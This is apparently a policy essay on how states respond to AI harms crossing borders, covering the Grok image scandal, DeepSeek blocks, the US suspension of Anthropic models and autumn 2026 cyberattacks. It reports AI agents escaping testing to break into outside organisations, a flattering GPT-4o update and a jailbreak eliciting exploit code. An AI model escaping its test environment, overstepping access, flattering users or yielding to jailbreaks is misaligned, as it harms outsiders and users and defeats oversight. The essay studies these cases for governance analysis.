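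A provider breaks the rule if its system's purpose is to make such images, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without much technical work and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The second condition matters most for Grok, which has many other uses, because it means a provider can't defend itself by pointing out that it built a general chatbot. The provider must also prevent foreseeable misuse and correct the misuse it observes or hears about, so part of its duty applies before the first victim complains.

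Even so, the ban might not have covered most of the images Grok made in January. Grok mostly put people in bikinis and other revealing clothes, while the ban concerns intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. A change that doesn't increase the exposure of intimate parts doesn't count as manipulation. The ban would have covered some of the images, and those of children may fall under the separate clause, but an unknown share of the 3 million could have been humiliating and still outside the ban. X's worldwide filter covers revealing clothing, so in this respect it is broader than the European rule.

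The ban had little visible effect on its first day. A German think tank, Agora Digitale Transformation, checked the ten most popular nudification websites and found nine still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. The one that had apparently gone offline was subject to Estonian law. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the Estonian case fits the problem Griffiths describes, that authorities can reach a company at home much more easily than one abroad. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep these tools from spreading. This is sensible, since a hard-to-find website may still depend on a well-known company for its customers.

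The ban binds all 27 member states, but it does not prove that simultaneous harm leads countries to adopt common rules, because these countries already had a parliament, a court and a treaty that lets them legislate together. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rests on Article 114 of that treaty, which allows common rules so that goods and services can move freely in the single market. The EU's interest under Article 114 is in avoiding 27 different rules for one product. Countries without a common market or legislature would first have to create a way to legislate together, and the Grok case gives little reason to think that they would do so for this kind of harm alone.

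### Did national law work?

Supporters of international rules can point out that authorities in seven countries, California and the Commission all began addressing the same fault within two weeks. Several of them then began collecting evidence on the same company. The two most prominent investigations continued into the autumn without a decision, and people in countries with weak laws had only the protection that X chose to give everyone.

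Someone who thinks national law was enough could point out that X restricted the function worldwide 16 days after introducing it. No treaty required this, and governments could not have negotiated one that quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok without needing anyone's permission. Two months later, EU lawmakers were already working on a ban, which took effect before the end of the year.

The second argument better explains how the flood of images ended. Pressure from national authorities and journalists, together with the threat to X's place in the app stores, was enough to make the company act. But this pressure only limited the damage. The CCDH's 3 million images all date from before X's first restriction, and Grok went on producing some sexualised images afterwards. A block on the twelfth or thirteenth day came too late for the people in the pictures, because others may have copied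 the images before X took them down.

Delay is a poor argument for a treaty, though. Ofcom and the Commission already have authority over X and can impose very large fines. Vergnolle asks whether Europe should keep adding rules when it has not vigorously enforced its existing ones, and the same question applies to a new treaty. A treaty that required Britain, India or Malaysia to prohibit sexual images of children would change nothing, because they already do. A broader treaty would have to settle whether an image is an offence because it is obscene, as in Malaysia, or because the person did not consent, as in Britain, and whether images of people in bikinis count.

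The duplicated work is a better reason to cooperate. Each regulator had to establish how Grok handled requests, what xAI knew and when X changed its filters, and the answers were largely the same for each. In the earlier example, where proving the fault accounts for 12 of the 15 units of cost, sharing the evidence made it worthwhile for every state to act. Britain and the EU can afford to investigate alone, but a small country may have to choose between blocking Grok without much evidence and doing nothing. That choice would be easier if it could use Ofcom's test results. An agreement to share evidence would be enough, and its members would not need identical laws on sexual images.

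Preventing the next case depends more on the company's home country. American authorities could have required xAI to test the function before its release, which would have protected people everywhere, but no federal regulator had officially responded two weeks after the release. The EU's ban now puts some of that duty on any provider that wants European customers. Other countries will benefit if providers apply the same safeguards outside the EU, known as the Brussels effect, but X's local filter for newly generated images suggests that they may not.

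National law helped victims least when the person who altered their pictures was abroad, because their governments may need another country's help to find or prosecute that person. X's worldwide filter helped these victims more than any national block did, because it also applied to users abroad. But X can remove the filter at any time, and the filter doesn't affect nudification sites or image generators that people run on their own computers.

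## Who can withdraw a faulty model, and which countries does that protect?

*Withdrawing* a model means taking it, or one of its functions, out of use in one country or everywhere. X could restrict Grok's image editing in every country at once, while a government abroad could only block Grok for its own residents. Since 2025, a provider, several host states and a home state have each withdrawn a model to some degree, and the European Commission has gained the power to demand a withdrawal.

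### How OpenAI undid its own update

OpenAI began releasing its GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the model's flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days, and users in countries with no AI law got the same repair as users in Europe.

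The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's practice answers using several *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the new signal favored agreement. Together with other changes, it weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

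Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But the automated test results looked good, none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Their approval was poor evidence of safety, since the fault was that the model pleased people too much. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to hold back a release.

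A provider can act this fast because it has both versions of the model and needs nobody's permission. But the same company also decides whether there is a fault. OpenAI quickly withdrew an update that embarrassed it and was easy to reverse, while X, whose users were enjoying the new function, took eleven days to limit Grok at all. OpenAI also hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, so a health ministry abroad had no way of knowing that the chatbot its residents used had just changed.

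The rollback didn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful ideas, and some users will have taken that endorsement seriously before Monday.

### What the blocks on DeepSeek left open

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that came very close to the leading ones, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). People could use it through DeepSeek's app and website, which sent their messages to the company's servers, or download the weights and run a copy themselves.

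Governments soon restricted the app, for different reasons. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data DeepSeek collected and where it stored them. The company answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. South Korea's privacy commission achieved more by negotiating. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there on 15 February and resumed them on 28 April, after changing how it handled Korean users' data. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because it sent Germans' data to China without adequate protection. Australia and Taiwan cited national security and barred DeepSeek from government systems, but private citizens could still use it.

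These measures were only partial bans. South Koreans who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone else could use the website. Australians could still use DeepSeek on their own phones. Because DeepSeek had published R1's weights under a licence that let anyone copy and alter them, other companies could offer the model from their own servers, as Microsoft and Amazon soon did.

Whether downloaded copies undermined the Garante's order depends on where the fault was. The privacy regulators objected to data going to China. A firm in Rome that ran R1 on its own computers would have sent nothing there, so downloading the model solved that problem. If R1 had been giving wrong drug doses, the downloaded copies would have given them too, despite the order.

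A block therefore protects only people who use the route it closes, even in the country that imposes it. A host state can also get a repair, as South Korea did, if the provider wants to return to its market. But DeepSeek's changes for Korean users did not by themselves help Italians.

### How the United States took two models away from everyone

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only about 50 organisations could use it, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. They wanted to use it to find software weaknesses before attackers did.

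On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Americans lost access too, although the order was aimed at foreigners. Anthropic's older models stayed available. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable had been out for three days, so the figure presumably counts people who could have used it.

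The reason was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found they could prompt Fable into identifying software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the department require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving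 a copy, was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

Export law is poorly suited to faulty products because it restricts foreigners, while a jailbreak works just as well for Americans. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* repeats reports that officials had wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely while they assessed the danger. If so, they used export controls because they had no law for recalling an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* also suggests that, without broader safety rules, private one-off orders may be the department's only option. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statute with a clear and transparent procedure.

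#### Who was safer for it

Unlike a flattering chatbot, a jailbroken Fable could cause harm across borders, because an attacker abroad could use it against a power company in a country that had blocked it. Withdrawing the model everywhere could protect potential victims in every country, and the home state's was the only government that could make that happen.

The withdrawal may have given little protection, because other models had the same abilities. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon work, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises an open letter in which nearly 80 cybersecurity specialists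 agreed that the models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. They thought the order mainly took useful tools away from defenders. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

The order led Anthropic to train a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day with the new classifier for users worldwide. In under three weeks, the developer's home state had obtained a fix that also reached users in other countries, although the problem may have been small.

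On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again, while foreign organisations had to wait. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was arranging access to Mythos when the order arrived. By 10 September it was testing the model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

#### How other governments reacted

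Britain asked for an exemption, and a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the most advanced AI in the world had been cut off for everyone in Britain, and argued for more "sovereign AI capability". The European Commission accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called them a "shared challenge" and said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). EU officials negotiated with the White House to get access back (The Next Web, 2026, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*), since Anthropic could no longer grant it.

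Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be a mistake for Canada not to diversify. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, described the ban as the use of a "kill switch" and cited a precedent from 2019, when Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela because of an American executive order.

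This was the first time a government had blocked a model made by a company in its own country while customers were using it, and the block had effects in every country that used the model. The research firm Gartner thought it was the first time any government had blocked a model already in use, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), but Indonesia had blocked Grok in January.

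### What the European Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on *general-purpose models*, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. As with the rest of the Act, the Commission can use these powers on providers based outside the EU (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

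The strongest power is in *Article 93* of the EU AI Act (European Commission). Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as getting the system back from those who have it or disabling it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

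Article 93 also lets the Commission demand measures to reduce a danger if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about *systemic risk*, which covers large-scale harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists examples including cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A model that flattered people into dangerous decisions might count as manipulative, but one that got drug doses wrong fits the list less well. However, the clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't mention systemic risk, so the Commission could arguably use it for an ordinary fault that hurt enough people.

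The procedure is slow compared with a provider's rollback. OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering update within five days. The Commission will usually want to request documents and evaluate the model first. It may then hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding instead of ordering a recall. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

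Staffing is another limit. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, found that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff. Soares also describes pressure from Washington, where President Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price" after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

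On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had caused several security incidents, Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen believes this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission had not ordered a recall by early December, when it was still assessing the two companies' replies about those incidents.

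If the Commission ever orders a recall, one decision will cover all 27 member states. That would help smaller states most, because countries such as Malta or Latvia could hardly evaluate a leading model alone. People outside the EU would benefit only through the Brussels effect, if the provider chose to repair or remove the model for everyone.

| Who acted | How quickly | Where it applied | What remained |
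|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | About 5 days from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback | Worldwide | Harm from advice people had already followed |
| Italy, DeepSeek | 10 days after R1's release | Italy | Downloaded copies and other companies' versions |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | 26 days after R1's release | South Korea, new downloads only | The website, installed apps and downloaded copies |
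| United States, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 days after release | Worldwide, because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans | Other models with similar abilities |
| European Commission, Article 93 | No recall in the first four months | The EU | Use outside the EU and downloaded copies |

The times are not fairly comparable, because the American order needed no public evidence, the Italian order concerned personal data, and OpenAI was correcting its own mistake.

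### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

OpenAI repaired GPT-4o by changing its system prompt and then its weights, and Anthropic repaired Fable by adding a classifier. Neither repair automatically reaches a downloaded copy, because the person running it chooses the prompt, decides whether to use a classifier and can keep the old weights indefinitely. The provider often doesn't know who has the faulty version. Discussing the GPT-4o episode, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said "you can't roll these things back" if the model is open source.

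People also fine-tune copies of open models and publish the results under new names, or use *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's answers. DeepSeek released six small distilled models alongside R1. A clinic may therefore run a model that inherited a fault from one it has never heard of, and a warning that names only the original will not alert the clinic.

How long the damage lasts depends on whom the fault hurts. If an open model gives wrong drug doses, the people running it will want a corrected version as soon as they hear of one, and their government can tell hospitals to install it. Some copies will stay uncorrected, but their number should fall. Each country can deal with its own hospitals, so this is still common-mode harm, although it takes longer to repair.

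A missing safeguard in an open model is worse, because people who want the model for undressing photographs or breaking into networks have every reason to keep the old copy. The victims may live in other countries and may never have used the model. Their governments can outlaw the file at home but can't delete it from a computer abroad. If the model were hosted, the provider's filter could protect those victims too, as X's worldwide filter did. With an open model, the product fault becomes a source of cross-border harm for as long as the copies are useful.

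A copied model can remain useful for faking sexual images for a long time, because even an old image generator can make images that humiliate somebody. The period may be shorter for cyberattacks, since defenders repair the flaws that older models can find. An order under Article 93 would do little in either case, because it would not affect the copies people already had.

This permanence appeals to countries worried about losing access. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios after the June order that Chinese models would make a good back-up for some purposes, because their open release lets foreigners use them with relatively little risk. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes them as a supply that American export controls cannot reach. A hospital that switches to a downloaded model is safe from a sudden order by Washington, but it has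 to find and install its own repairs.

### Less need for one treaty, more need for another

When a provider repairs a fault for everyone within days, governments have little left to negotiate about. A government proposing a treaty on flattering chatbots in May 2025 would have had to explain what the treaty would add, because most users no longer had the problem.

The rollback dealt with one update, but OpenAI still needed to fix the weakness behind it, which was that it hadn't tested for sycophancy before release. OpenAI has promised to run such tests, but it can drop that promise, which doesn't bind other providers. A treaty could require every provider to run them. But when providers correct their mistakes quickly, few voters see the harm those tests would prevent, so better corrections will probably weaken the demand for rules.

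The June withdrawal had the opposite effect. A host state can block a foreign model for its own residents, but it can't restore access to one that has been withdrawn. Britain and the EU needed the United States to act, much as the United States had once needed Canada to deal with the smelter at Trail.

The idea of an agreement came up within the week. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, government leaders had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said afterwards that they had discussed a forum in which democratic countries could work on safety standards under American leadership. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that Lehane described common standards as a way to help ensure "continued access to the frontier models". Other countries would in effect accept safety rules in return for supply. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google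 DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also called for an American-led coalition, but that no binding commitments emerged.

It isn't clear that the United States needs such a bargain. The German Marshall Fund argues that it does, because Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry, and export controls on advanced AI won't work without those countries. Leicht is more doubtful, since no other country is close enough in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider. The allies also have alternatives to a treaty. The Decoder found European experts split between those who wanted large joint investment in European AI and those who thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A country that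 invests in its own model will have less need of a foreign government's promise, but only after some years.

Restoring the models reduced the urgency but not the dependence. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the American government also asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners at first. The day after Fable returned, *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026) described the administration as still keeping allies from the most powerful models.

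An agreement on access could also conflict with safety. The United States was able to act three days after Fable's release because it had not promised anyone that the model would stay available. If it had to consult its allies first, it would be slower to withdraw a dangerous model, and people in those countries would be exposed for longer. Governments that depend on a foreign model want its home state to be able to stop it quickly when it is faulty, but not for any other reason. In June, they and the United States could not agree on whether it had stopped Fable because of a fault or for another reason.

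## Have AI harms that did cross borders brought states closer to an agreement?

If states make treaties mainly because harm crosses borders, AI harms that did so should have drawn governments together more than the Grok images did. Those images led mostly to separate national responses, along with a joint statement by 61 data protection authorities. Two other series of events in 2026 allow a comparison. Hackers used AI to attack organisations around the world, and AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems.

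### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers use software in which AI agents look for weaknesses in a network and exploit them. Security specialists designed such software to test defences. It works faster and more thoroughly than a human attacker, and it costs little because it can run on cheap open-weight models or on illegally resold access to hosted models. The best-known example is ARTEX, which the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use.

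The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and it did not find that AI had given them new methods. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

In Japan, companies sent the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with 10 a day in September and 5 or 6 in April. Six breaches since April had each exposed the data of more than ten million people. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) explains that the cumulative total since April, about 260 million, is twice Japan's population because many people's data leaked more than once.

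These figures cover all unauthorised access, with or without AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com article, says that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but its summary does not give the proportion. The number of separate attacks may also have risen less than the number of reports. When a company outsources its data processing, the company and its contractor may both report the same breach, so one break-in at a contractor with 100 clients could produce 101 reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) indicates that such breaches have become much more common.

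On 22 October the European Commission detected a cyberattack on its systems that reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). This was the first time the EU had reported an attack involving an AI tool (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms*). South Korea also suffered attacks that threatened banks and public services (Jumali, 2026, *Puluhan Juta Data Pelanggan Bocor di Jepang, AI Disorot*). On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October.

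Some of these attacks must have crossed borders, but nobody has published how many. The FBI did not name the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), and the European Commission's spokesman declined to say who had attacked it (Xinhua, 2026, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October*). If a hacker in Osaka steals data from a company in Tokyo, the harm stays within Japan, even if the hacker used a foreign model.

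### Joint warnings and separate defences

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint alert that AI would transform both cyberattack and defence. They warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months", and this forecast proved correct that autumn. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes the alert as a precursor to the November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The five governments were already worried before the attacks rose, so the alert is evidence that they cooperated, but not that they were responding to the harm.

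The published responses since then have been mostly national. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, promised a package of emergency measures. In a press release, *Cyber chief*, the NCSC called for urgent investment in British defences and blamed years of "tech on the cheap". American agencies issued advice and helped the organisations under attack. The European Commission took several of its applications offline and worked with CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions.

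Of the two joint statements, the one on the Grok images had more signatures. But cyber agencies and police do much of their joint work in private, and an investigation may become public only after an arrest. A statement by 61 privacy regulators may also have required less of their governments than sharing secret intelligence with one ally would.

Governments had less need for a new hacking treaty because they already had one. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in 2001, requires its members to make hacking a crime and help one another investigate it. In December 2024 the United Nations adopted a second cybercrime treaty. Both treaties are better evidence than anything governments did in the autumn of 2026 that harm crossing borders can lead to binding agreements. However, they deal with the people who attack computers, and don't specify what an AI provider must test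 before releasing a model that attackers might use.

### Many attackers with one model

If twenty groups of hackers in ten countries used the same AI model to attack hospitals in fifty countries, the harm would be spillover, as in the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. The attacks would resemble common-mode harm because they would happen at about the same time and share a cause. But the hospitals would not be using the model, so banning it there would not protect them.

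The hospitals may also share the software that contains the weakness. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, explains that the program exploited a known flaw. Microsoft had released a fix, or *patch*, two months before the attack, but many hospitals had not installed it. The attack, later traced to a group linked to North Korea, was spillover, but it spread so widely because of a common-mode weakness.

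An attack that uses AI can therefore be both spillover and a common-mode failure. It is spillover because it comes from the attackers' model, so the victims can't stop it by changing their own use of AI. If the victims share vulnerable software, the attack also causes a common-mode failure, but they can patch or replace that software.

There are three ways to respond to this kind of hacking, and a foreign government's help matters more for some than for others. Arresting a hacker usually requires cooperation from the country where the hacker lives. If the hackers use a hosted model, its provider can cut off their access, which protects victims in every country. Nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model that hackers have already downloaded, which is one reason the NCSC's reference to cheap open models matters. A software company can write a patch that works in every country, but each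 organisation then has to install it.

AI also helps developers patch vulnerabilities. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said the Linux project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Much of the internet runs on the Linux operating system, and everyone who uses it can install those patches, whatever their government has done about AI.

The NCSC's finding that good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks weakens the case for a treaty on this kind of spillover. In the ten-state example, a country with a local remedy doesn't need a promise from its neighbours. The remedy here costs more than blocking a chatbot, because hospitals and town councils must replace old systems and hire people to maintain the new ones. But each country can do this alone, and mostly protects itself by doing so.

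Attacks by AI agents are currently easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. If models also began to find new flaws faster than defenders could patch them, good security practice would protect victims less. Countries would then have a stronger interest in which models other countries allow providers to release.

### Agents that broke into other organisations

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and datasets online. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that Claude gained unauthorised access to all three, but does not name them or their countries.

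The companies were testing their models, and the harm fell on outsiders who could not have avoided it by giving up ChatGPT or Claude. In that respect, these incidents resemble the fumes from the Trail smelter more closely than any other AI case does. But it isn't clear that the harm crossed a border. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris, and the European Commission has had to ask whether the agents broke into any organisation based in the EU.

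The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Both gave documents to its AI Office voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin reports that the office's first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of. Stanciuc cites people who told Bloomberg that by 4 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January.

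The Commission may not have the power to punish either company for the incidents. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, but it exempts research. Lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing, but people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This may depend partly on whether the models were already on sale in Europe, since the exemption for testing applies before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as the first test of how far the Act reaches.

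The dispute affects whether Europe needs a treaty. If the Commission is right, it can use access to the European market to influence how American companies run tests in the United States, so it has less need for a promise from the US government. If the lawyers are right, the EU can act when a company sells a dangerous model in Europe, but not when a test in California goes wrong and an agent breaks into a firm in Lyon. The EU could widen its law, but European officials would struggle to inspect tests abroad without American help.

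So far, the EU has pursued the matter under its own law and sent its requests to the companies. As in the Grok case, one inquiry covers all 27 member states.

### Is rivalry between the United States and China to blame?

Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that competition between the United States and China has stalled talks on global AI governance, an explanation that has little to do with where a harm starts. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them by itself, so it has no incentive to let a treaty constrain them. China can't accept inspections that let outsiders see its companies' model weights and training methods. Each country also fears that the other would gain a decisive advantage by developing superintelligence first.

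Many countries that lack leading AI companies care more about getting access to the best models than about restricting them. The United States has withdrawn from the World Health Organization and from climate agreements, so a new global treaty on any subject looks unlikely.

The paper concludes that rapid progress may only become possible after a crisis. Its main example of success is the 2008 financial crisis. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, and governments responded by creating the Financial Stability Board and agreeing on new bank capital requirements. COVID-19 is the main example of failure, because governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines. WannaCry led Britain to reorganise its response to cyberattacks but produced little international governance because, the paper argues, no institution had the authority to act.

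From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues infer that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules under four conditions:

- The problem is clear and undeniable.
- The harm affects all the major powers equally.
- It occurs in a field where people already trust technical experts.
- Institutions for coordination already exist.

The second condition, that all the major powers suffer equally, fits poorly with the view that spillover drives treaties. When smoke from one country makes people ill in another, the harm is unequal and there is somebody to blame. Common-mode harm seems more likely to meet the condition, because many governments face the same problem and none of them caused it. But whether the major powers suffer equally is a separate question from whether the harm crossed a border. The financial crisis, for example, was also a spillover, which spread from American mortgages to banks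 abroad.

Most failures of a single AI model would not meet this condition either. People in China mostly use Chinese models, so a faulty update to ChatGPT could harm users in a hundred countries and hardly affect China. The American and Chinese governments, whose agreement matters most, would then have very different reasons to act.

The autumn attacks met only some of the four conditions. Cybersecurity has trusted experts, and governments already had treaties and a permanent United Nations forum on how states should behave in cyberspace. But the harm consisted of many separate break-ins, which organisations could blame on criminals or their own neglected systems. It did not obviously affect the major powers equally, and no single disaster forced leaders to respond. On Chatham House's account, one wouldn't expect a new treaty to follow from these attacks, or from the agent incidents, which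 were smaller still.

This fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because a supporter can say that any harm that led to no agreement wasn't a big enough crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues also derived their four conditions from the same three crises the conditions are supposed to explain. An AI disaster that met all four would be a harder test. If the major powers still agreed on nothing, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

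Rivalry between states doesn't rule out every treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union were still Cold War adversaries at the time of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, but within five months governments had adopted two binding conventions. One requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that may send radioactive material across borders, and the other deals with emergency help. These were narrow agreements about a kind of spillover that had just frightened much of Europe, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already provided a place to negotiate them.

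A similar agreement on AI could require states to warn one another when an agent escapes from a test. Inspectors wouldn't need to see anyone's model weights, so China's main objection would be much weaker. The United States might still refuse, because the companies with the most to report are mostly American.

Rivalry between the United States and China also can't explain why allies don't do more among themselves. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU could make binding promises to one another about AI without waiting for either country. They may think such promises are pointless if the leading providers' home states stay out, or they may fear losing access to American models. Both reasons concern their dependence on the United States, which would remain a problem even if China had no AI industry.

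### How much can three cases show?

| | Grok images | Autumn cyberattacks | Agent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the harm cross borders? | Sometimes | Probably often, but few attackers are known | Not publicly established |
| Could the victims' country stop it by giving up the product? | Mostly | No, but better security would have prevented most of it | No |
| What did authorities do separately? | Blocks, investigations and new laws | Warnings, advice and spending on defence | The EU's AI Office began an inquiry |
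| What did they do together? | 61 authorities issued a statement | The Five Eyes had issued an alert beforehand | The EU's inquiry covers 27 countries |

Of these cases, Grok involved the most common-mode harm, and it also most clearly led to a new binding rule for several countries, the EU's ban on nudification tools. If spillover across borders were the main reason states agree to such rules, one would expect the opposite. But the EU already had the institutions to pass such a ban, and sexual images of children provoke an outrage that a stolen customer database rarely does.

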